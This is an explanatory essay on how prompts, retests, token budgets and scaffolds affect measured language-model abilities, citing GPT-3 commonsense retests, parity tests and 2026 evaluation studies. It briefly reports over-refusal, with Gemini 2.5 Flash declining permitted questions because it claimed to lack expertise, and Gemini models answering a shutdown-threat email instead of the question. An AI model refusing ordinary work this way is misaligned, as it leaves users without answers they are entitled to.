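These figures are for single tokens from fairly small models, and forcing a whole page of reasoning is much harder. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that there are outputs of the self-attention layer, one component of such models, that no prompt below a certain length can produce. But the percentages are minimums, since the algorithm may have missed prompts that would have worked.

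*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single Transformer of fixed size, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. For that network, "some prompt works" is true of every task a computer can do. The proof doesn't show that GPT-3 or any other trained model is such a network. But it does show why "some prompt works" is weak evidence of ability, because the prompt in this case is a program that the network runs. A new laptop could also prepare a tax return if somebody wrote the software, but we don't normally credit the laptop with knowing tax law.

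### Telling drawing out from supplying

Testers have a few ways to tell whether a prompt has drawn out an ability or supplied it.

The simplest check is to keep the prompt and change the question. A prompt that says to output 57 will fail on 24 + 34, and so will a prompt that an algorithm has tuned to a single answer. A prompt that draws out the model's ability to do arithmetic should work for sums nobody had in mind when writing it. The same check catches memorised answers, provided the model hasn't seen the new questions before.

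How much the prompt reveals about the particular problem also matters. "Think step by step" is the same sentence for every problem, so it cannot improve scores on a thousand different problems by supplying their answers. A hint such as "start by moving the red block" may supply most of the solution. This is Kambhampati's distinction between adding knowledge of the problem and urging another attempt.

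Worked examples fall in between, because they can show a model which task to do or give it a pattern to copy. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, examined ReAct, a prompt format that mixes written reasoning with actions and had become popular for bringing out a model's reasoning. The software company PromptLayer summarized an earlier version of the study in *Why Today's Top AI Can't Plan* (2024). PromptLayer attributes ReAct's success in a simulated household to models imitating the examples in the prompt. If that is right, the examples supplied much of what the format seemed to draw out of the models.

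A tester can also give the same prompt to a weaker model. If a model with little skill does just as well, the prompt probably supplied the answer. Reynolds and McDonell's translation scores, reported in the first section, allow a rough comparison. Ten example translations raised the score by 9.2 points on both the smaller and the larger version of GPT-3. The bare labels "French:" and "English:" raised it by 7.6 points on the smaller model and 14.6 on the larger. The labels contain no translations, and the larger model gained nearly twice as much from them, so they very likely drew out translation ability that the larger model had more of. The comparison is less useful when the weaker model fails, because a model may be too weak to use even an answer given in the prompt.

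Harding and Sharadin count a model after further training as a new model, so its success doesn't directly show what the old one could do. But if the further training needed very little computing power compared with the original training, they take the success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

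Kambhampati objects that training a model on planning problems and their solutions only turns planning into recall. His group's limited attempts at such training produced no significant improvement. Testing the model on new problems can partly address this objection, though the model might still be recalling patterns common to the old and new problems. A success after training shows more about what the model already knew when the skill is too large to learn from the training examples alone. A hundred examples could probably teach a model to answer "yo be real" to every question about horses, so that behavior would reveal nothing about what it knew before. But a model that had never seen French could not learn it from a hundred examples, so one that translates French well after so little training must have learned most of its French earlier.

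### Two philosophical accounts of ability

*Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Anthony Kenny's 1975 example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye by luck once in a lifetime. Kenny held that the player still lacks the ability to hit it, so doing something doesn't imply being able to do it. In another of his examples, a person can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but can't pick a red one or a black one on request. A guessing model is in a similar position with yes/no questions. It can always answer yes or no, but it can't give the right answer on request.

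In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) defends the opposite view about single occasions, that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion. His example is Susie, a young child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1%. But if being able required control, which Susie doesn't have, the answer should be zero. Mandelkern still accepts that doing something once doesn't show that a person can do it in general.

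Disputes about language models are usually about general abilities, and Kenny and Mandelkern agree that one success is not enough to show a general ability. The Encyclopedia also discusses the opposite case, a good golfer who misses an easy putt but has presumably not lost the ability to make it. A recent theory in its survey, by Romy Jaster, accounts for both the golfer and the darts player. It defines an ability as success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which someone intends to succeed. How high that proportion must be remains open, as it did for the "capable" model in the previous section.

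Harding and Sharadin adapt this tradition to language models. They think most researchers implicitly use a simple definition, on which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, including some way of prompting it. Requiring reliability rules out the lucky darts player but not the Kevin who has memorised the vases. So on their account, a model can do X if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X.

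They say a model tries to do X when doing X is the best explanation of its output, and they don't mean that the model has intentions. They propose a test. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. A model told to output 57 fails the first half of the test. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to say 57, but it fails the second half, because its answer will probably change when the wording does. GPT-3's two answers about the eclipse also fail the first half.

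To evaluate a model, they would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, and see how often the rest are correct. Reynolds and McDonell had made a similar suggestion about GPT-3's blank lines. The tester should decide in advance what counts as an attempt. The definition keeps half of the elicitation asymmetry, since success under one set of conditions is still enough to establish an ability and no single failure rules it out. But the success now has to be reliable and of the right kind.

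On this account, a model that adds small numbers correctly but produces random digits for large ones succeeds nearly every time it tries, because the random digits don't count as attempts and the tester discards them. Harding and Sharadin recognize this problem and warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit that some tasks, such as translation, may not allow any change that is clearly irrelevant. Still, their test is more useful than asking whether a model "really" understands addition, because two people who disagree about that could run the test and get the same result.

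### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

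Few successes are better evidence of ability than these solutions. A model can't produce a valid proof by guessing. The problems were open, so there was no known solution to memorise, although parts of an argument could resemble published work. Many of the papers came with machine-checked proofs, in which a program verifies every logical step, so a shortcut that only looks like a proof would not pass. Using a single prompt also leaves little room for the Clever Hans effect, and nobody could have steered the model towards the answers because they weren't yet known. OpenAI chose which outputs to publish, but that choice doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

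Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without machine-checked proofs might be wrong. Any errors would lower the count, but the checked proofs already show that the model can prove new theorems.

Even here, people disagree about what the ability is. When Quanta Magazine asked Kambhampati about an earlier OpenAI success, on the unit distance problem in geometry in May 2026, he replied that "we are in wondrous times". He doesn't deny such results, but his working hypothesis is that the models stitch together remembered patterns of reasoning, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning from first principles. We don't need to settle this to know whether a model can find new proofs, but it matters more for predicting which problems the model will fail on.

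The roughly 3,600 problems without a published result are much harder to interpret. Some may be false as stated, or impossible to settle with the usual axioms, and human mathematicians had not solved them either. The effort was also modest for hard research problems, since OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

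We can learn little from the total, as a simple statistical model shows. Suppose the language model attempted each problem once, and that it can solve some of the problems with the same probability on each try but can never solve the others. Suppose also that all 372 results count as successes.

| Chance of success per attempt on a solvable problem | Solvable problems implied by 372 successes | Share of the unsolved problems that are solvable |
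|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 410 | 1% |
| 30% | 1,240 | 24% |
| 10% | 3,720 | 92% |

Solving 372 problems out of 4,000 is compatible with a model that has solved nearly everything it can and with one that could eventually solve nearly everything on the list. OpenAI could narrow this down by running the same prompts again. If the model solved most of the 372 a second time but almost none of the others, the remaining problems would probably be beyond it at that budget. If it missed many of the 372 and solved several hundred new ones, the first failures were largely bad luck. It would also help to sort the failures by cause, as the evaluation organisation METR does in its own tests. Outside researchers can't do either while the model remains unreleased, but they can check the published proofs.

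## What happened when early published failures were tested again?

Some of the failures that critics published in 2020 were documented well enough that others have tested them again. The best-known set comes from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, who later ran the nonsense-question test described in the previous section. Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that GPT-3 wrote fluent English with little grasp of the world, and they printed six failures. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw.

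### The 157 tests of August 2020

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. He ran 157 tests covering about 80 questions, asking nearly every question once at temperature zero and once at a more random setting. Marcus and Davis published the full list in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) and scored 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

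Before sending the questions to Summers-Stay, they tried them in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped any that the game answered sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped questions. The game's developer, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), had warned on 2 August that the game was a poor test of GPT-3. He had trained the model further on adventure stories, and the first response to a custom prompt came from GPT-2, GPT-3's much weaker predecessor.

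Gwern complained that the game had distorted the results, and pointed out that GPT-3 itself solved about half of the questions the game had got wrong. This is a fair criticism of the totals. Marcus and Davis had kept only questions that a related system got wrong, so a score of 45% is little evidence of how GPT-3 would do on ordinary questions. They themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the list as a benchmark. But the complaint is weaker against the individual failures, since Summers-Stay ran all 157 tests on GPT-3 and not on the game.

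The full list also shows how much the settings mattered. At temperature zero, GPT-3 proposed sawing up the door, but at the other setting it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. In another of the six printed failures, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 continued with the history of a cremation association. At temperature zero, it had given an acceptable answer, that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. So for at least two of the six, the same model had already succeeded with the same prompt.

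Some of the successes look doubtful too. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis counted all three answers as correct. But it also wrote that the drinker died after grape juice. They explained the grape juice answer by saying that statements about dying often follow sentences like "So you drink it." If so, GPT-3 may have got the other three right for the same bad reason.

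### The 2022 retests

In March 2022 another sceptic, Gary Smith, tried two of the Marcus and Davis prompts and got sensible answers. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), he suspected OpenAI's contractors of writing in good answers by hand. OpenAI denied it, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The post could not establish whether OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it or Smith had drawn different random samples.

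Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, then ran the prompts from all six published failures through a newer version of GPT-3, with the wording essentially unchanged. Four answers were clearly right, including those about the grape juice, the table and the lemonade. He gave half a mark for the answer about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, and none for a story about buying Jack a top, which GPT-3 ended with "He will like a bottom."

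Davis and Marcus (2022) responded on 7 June by testing the whole set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. They ran 80 examples once each on text-davinci-002, which was a current version of GPT-3 at the time, using its default temperature of 0.7.

| Date | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

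Chance could easily have produced a five-point rise with this many questions. The two rows are also not quite comparable, because the first combines two settings. Davis and Marcus thought the new version had improved, with fewer bizarre answers and subtler mistakes, but their strict scoring captured little of this. For example, they marked an otherwise good answer about eating soup without a spoon as wrong because it also suggested asking for a fork.

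Some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven. In 2022 it answered five. In 2020, at temperature zero, it also answered that a child was born in Barcelona, where the mother was, rather than in Tokyo, where the father was. The 2022 version answered that the child was born on an airplane. Each question was run only once in 2022, so we can't tell whether the new version was worse at these questions or gave wrong answers by chance.

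### What a retest of failures can detect

Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tested only questions GPT-3 got wrong, so he could find improvement but never decline. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and gets 50 right and 50 wrong on the first test. The table shows the expected results if testers then run all 100 questions on a new version.

| New version's chance of success per question | Old failures now right | Old successes now wrong | New total out of 100 |
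|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (worse) | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 |
| 50% (unchanged) | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 |
| 60% (better) | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 |

Someone who retests only the old failures sees just the second column, where even the worse version appears to have fixed 20 problems. Real questions differ in difficulty, and those a model fails are harder on average, so an unchanged model would answer some of them correctly on a retest, but usually fewer than half.

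This probably affected Alexander's result. The table and the lemonade were two of the four failures he found corrected, but the 2020 model had already handled both at its other setting. His result of four out of six is therefore weak evidence of how much GPT-3 had improved.

Retesting failures is a good way to answer a different question, which is whether any model of this kind can solve a problem that earlier ones failed. Alexander also tried nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 in January 2020, and counted between five and seven correct answers. In a reply quoted in Alexander's follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he thought the underlying problem remained.

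### Better prompts for the same model

Alexander's main retest ran the same prompts on a newer model, so it can't show that Marcus and Davis had prompted GPT-3 badly. The 2020 model might have lacked an ability that the 2022 model had. To show that a prompt caused a failure, a tester has to try a different prompt on the same model.

Marcus and Davis had done this themselves with the grape juice example. They told the original GPT-3 that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe". It correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. The success is also weak evidence because there were only two options, and running the same prompt with bleach in place of grape juice would have been a useful check.

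Alexander's better example was the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". GPT-3 continued it with "Spanish", which Marcus had counted as an error when the older GPT-2 did it. Alexander pointed out that Americans don't normally tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English. When he asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the same model answered "English". With the first prompt, Marcus had not really asked the question he meant to ask.

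Word in Context is a benchmark with many questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The GPT-3 paper reported a score slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* reports that later in 2020, one of the company's developers posted a prompt that worked by having GPT-3 think the question through before answering. *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* (Brockman, 2023) reran the benchmark on every available version of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. Even the original scored at least 60%, and each later version did better.

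The original model therefore already had some of this ability, though 60% is a modest score. A model that knew the answer to one question in five and guessed the rest would score about the same. Brockman also used the development set, which people usually use to improve their prompts, so the score may be slightly too high.

The gains were much larger on part of BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how Suzgun and colleagues built this benchmark in 2022 by selecting, from more than 200 tasks, 23 on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. They then asked Google's PaLM, with no further training, to write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

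One of the tasks, Web of Lies, gives a chain of claims about who is lying. If Ann tells the truth, Ben says Ann lies, and Cara says Ben lies, then Ben is lying and Cara is telling the truth. With the usual prompt, which gave five examples without reasoning, PaLM scored about 50% at every model size. With chain of thought, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest version to nearly 100% for the largest. The first set of scores was therefore misleading about both whether the models could do the task and whether larger ones would do it better.

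### The parity test

The failure in Gwern's own parity test, where GPT-3's probabilities stayed near fifty-fifty, held up better. According to *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, Gwern put spaces between the digits so that GPT-3 received each one separately, which removed one likely cause of failure. GPT-3 still mostly copied the answer from the line before.

The evenly split probabilities are better evidence than a list of wrong answers, which could come from unlucky sampling. If GPT-3 had had any grasp of parity under those conditions, however weak, it should have given the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

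Web of Lies is a parity problem. The answer flips each time someone says that the previous person lies, and stays the same when someone says that the previous person tells the truth, so the solver needs to know whether the number of flips is odd or even. A model that writes out its reasoning can record the answer after each person and then decide only whether the next statement flips it, while a model that must answer immediately has to combine all the statements at once.

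Gwern suspected that the same approach might work for parity, though he called it "somewhat cheating". Another early user reported that GPT-3 could follow the written-out procedure almost perfectly. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) adds theoretical support. It studied a very small network trained only to tell whether the first and last characters of a string match. The network could solve parity without further training by making such comparisons one after another and feeding each result into the next.

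Much stronger models still make parity errors when they don't write out steps. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to give only the number as its answer. It was right on all 30 strings of up to four digits, which would almost never happen by guessing, but it answered that 11000 has an odd number of ones. Sato was looking for the shortest string that produced any error, so the error doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 fails on most five-digit strings. The result is about answers given without working, and GPT-3's failure is best read the same way. Working doesn't prevent every such error, since Sato also found that a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced.

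### Later models and their training data

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered all fifteen of the Marcus problems that Alexander had quoted, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. The tester had first asked it for short answers, so the prompt had changed slightly along with the model.

By then the questions had been online for years, and GPT-4 might have seen them in training. One commenter doubted that this would help much, because posts discussing the failures mostly repeated GPT-3's bad answers. But the 2020 article also included good answers, such as moving the table through the doorway on its side or with its legs off. In 2022, GPT-3's answer was to turn the table sideways when Davis and Marcus tested it, and to remove the legs when Alexander did.

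The model may have memorized that advice, though most people would give the same advice. The article also printed a good ending to the story about Jack's top, but the 2022 model still got it wrong. Marcus and Davis had posted comments on many of their other questions, yet text-davinci-002 scored only 50% on the set, so if those comments were in its training data, they helped little.

A few people did try new questions of the same kind. Alexander tested a similar example alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. Another commenter reworded a couple of the problems for GPT-4, and it did just as well. These checks make pure memorisation less likely, but they are few and informal. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found enough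 published information to judge the overlap for only 9.

The same doubt applies to BIG-Bench. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that some BIG-Bench examples had leaked into GPT-4's training data. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could solve some questions by using shortcuts. For instance, in a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, three "L" commands always meant a triangle.

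Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones. On the new Web of Lies, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 43%, compared with 5.5% for random answers. The new puzzles need more steps, and some include people who can't be identified as truthful or lying. We therefore can't tell from the lower score how much of the earlier success came from leaked examples.

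## How much do prompts, tools and budgets change the scores of current models?

An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score with little elicitation and its score with careful elicitation. Some of the gaps in the previous section were huge, such as PaLM's on Web of Lies, but those models are several years old. In studies from 2025 and 2026, rewording a prompt usually changes a recent model's average score by a few points at most. A larger token budget can add more than ten points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. Most models in these studies are from 2024 and 2025, and the newest one in the study of budgets is from April 2026, so the gaps could be different for the best models of late 2026.

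### Wording

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five of the most popular prompting tricks on six models, using 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. The best known is to add "Let's think step by step" to a question. The 2022 study that introduced it reported an average improvement of about 36%, but the replication found no improvement on average. This may be partly because newer models often write out their reasoning without being asked, but GPT-3.5 often didn't, and it gained nothing either.

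Another trick was to add an emotional phrase such as "This is very important to my career". The original study reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues checked its published numbers and found that it had emphasised the best of its eleven phrases. The average improvement over all eleven was about 4% on the same group of tasks. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama 3 models. The replication used 150 questions per benchmark, too few to detect a gain of a few points for a single model, so it is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

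Some of the apparent effect of wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in twelve paraphrased templates and scored the multiple-choice answers in two ways. The older method takes the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The other uses a second language model to judge whether the response is right, given the question and the correct answer.

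With the older method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. A tester using the older method with an unlucky template would have reported a score no better than guessing for a model that could answer nine questions in ten. The problem seems to be rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring in general. On a mathematics benchmark where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, scores barely depended on the template with either method.

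Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. These verdicts also show that a model's average score can stay stable across templates while its results on individual questions change a lot. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2 was right with some of the twelve templates and wrong with others on 48% of the sampled questions.

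In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times beginning with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer the following question". The two wordings did about equally well overall. But on one question the success rate was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. Chance can't explain differences that large over 100 attempts per wording, and the researchers found no way to predict which wording would suit which question.

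When a critic publishes one wrong answer, defenders are therefore often right that a trivial rewording could fix it. But rewording may equally well turn a right answer into a wrong one. Over a few hundred questions these changes mostly cancel, so a low average is much harder to blame on the wording.

The same experiment complicates earlier advice about temperature, because it shows that one run at temperature zero is not always enough. Meincke and colleagues used that setting, which should make a model's answers nearly repeatable. Even so, with the standard prompt, GPT-4o was right in most of the 100 runs on about 47% of the questions, but right in every run on only about 30%.

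Two later reports in the series tested more colourful prompts. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering five models tips of up to a trillion dollars and threatening to kick a puppy had no meaningful effect on overall accuracy. Scores on single questions swung by up to 36 points, but these swings are weaker evidence than those in the first report because each prompt had only 25 attempts per question. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time by chance, and the study allowed thousands of such comparisons. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, found that telling six models they were world-class experts did not reliably improve their accuracy.

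Both reports found prompts that caused spurious failures. One prompt contained an email threatening to shut the model down, and two Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer an average of 10.56 times in 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Prompts also produced a few gains. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by nearly ten points but had no such effect on the other models.

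Rewording a prompt can change how models rank even when it barely changes their scores, since a point or two can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), even the mildest prompt changes tested altered the ranking of six open-weight models on about half of the tasks.

### Asking for reasoning

Asking for written reasoning was once the most valuable prompting technique, but developers now train many models to reason before they answer, whatever the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight such models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One prompt just asked the question, a second cast the model as an LSAT instructor and prescribed the reasoning steps, and a third asked for only the letter of the answer. The table shows accuracy on 1,037 questions for two of the strongest models and the two weakest.

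| Model | Plain question | Expert role and set steps | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

The strong models had almost no room to improve, so their results alone would be weak evidence about the effect of prompting. The small models had plenty of room but didn't gain noticeably either. On a separate test of only 77 questions, the small Llama model had scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the letter-only prompt. That difference, which a critic or a defender could have cited as strong evidence, disappeared on the larger set.

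The letter-only prompt did not lower accuracy because the models still reasoned before writing the letter. When Ku switched this reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to eight points. Written reasoning still helps, but testers now control it mainly through a setting rather than the prompt.

Results are more mixed for models without built-in reasoning. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 195 Python programming tasks. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the number of tasks GPT-3.5-Turbo solved from about 82 to 90, but raised GPT-4o's only from about 83 to 85. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered both models' scores. The trend was reversed for Alibaba's Qwen models, where examples slightly hurt the older version and slightly helped the newer one. Most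 of these differences are only a few tasks, so many could be due to chance.

The benefit also depends on the task. *PILAPS* (2026) is an English and Chinese benchmark about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. A step-by-step prompt changed the average accuracy of eight models by less than a point on the benchmark's specially constructed items but helped more on another part.

### Token budgets

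In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of token budgets called *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran five benchmarks on six models from May 2025 to March 2026, three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They also reused the institute's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

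They gave each model several kinds of help that ordinary benchmark runs lack. Token budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the defaults. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, software replaced the earlier parts with the model's own summary of them. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On the five main benchmarks, each task had ten runs. In five of them the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

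The next table shows how many percentage points the models gained, on average, when the budget rose from the largest in common use to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → study's limit (tokens) | Increase | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 10 times | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 78 times | 8.3 | 15.5 |
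| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 625 times | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different amounts. TerminalBench's gain was small, but its budget rose by only 40%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, close to the FrontierMath figure. HealthBench was insensitive to budget, gaining at most half a point from a 625-fold increase. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gain varied so much between models that the reported spread was nearly as large as the average gain.

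McFadyen and colleagues also looked at whether scores were still rising at the limit. They counted a curve as levelled off if it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

- **HealthBench:** All six models levelled off within the usual budget.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** Without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between the usual budget and the limit. Only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving.
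- **FrontierMath:** The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving.
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** Results were mixed, with no clear pattern by age.
- **TerminalBench:** All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.
- **Cyber challenges:** On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.
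- **The Last Ones:** In this simulated attack on a computer network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

If a curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, though only for that scaffold and those rules. The study used one simple scaffold throughout, and a better one might have made a flat curve rise again.

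### Why small budgets can hide progress

A fixed budget can underrate a newer model more than an older one. Suppose an older model solves 40% of a set of problems with one million tokens and 42% with ten million, while a newer model solves 45% and 65%. The measured improvement would be five points with the smaller budget and 23 with the larger. These numbers are made up, but the FrontierMath curves have roughly this shape.

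To find out where the newer models' gains came from, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six. On several benchmarks, the tasks newly within reach were mostly hard, and hard tasks may need longer runs.

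By contrast, newer models gained less than older ones on all five main benchmarks when the researchers divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them. On FrontierMath, ten short runs were worse than one long run for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each trend is based on only six models, but they suggest that a small budget most understates a new model's abilities when it cuts one long attempt short, and that extra attempts matter less.

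### Feedback as help

Telling a model whether its answer is right is a form of help. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing multiple submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A programmer could often give such feedback by running the code, and a mathematician could by using a proof checker, but someone asking a question that nobody can yet answer couldn't. McFadyen and colleagues make the same distinction and ask evaluators to justify whether they give feedback by the situation they want to learn about.

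Even the runs without feedback included some hidden help, because the study counted a run as successful if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A real user would have to know which answer to keep. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or only the last answer counted. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

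Among the runs that failed despite feedback on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, roughly nine in ten ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and only about one in ten because the tokens ran out. More tokens alone would probably not have made most of these runs succeed, though a different prompt or scaffold might have. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs used up their whole budget, so those failures are much less informative.

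### Scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, plans its steps and feeds results back to it. Companies have put a lot of work into scaffolds for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so people sometimes suspect that evaluators with simpler scaffolds underrate the models. METR checked this in February 2026 for its best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

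METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate those actions. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

The commercial tools did no better. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

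METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens. Its results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit, so METR reran the test with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

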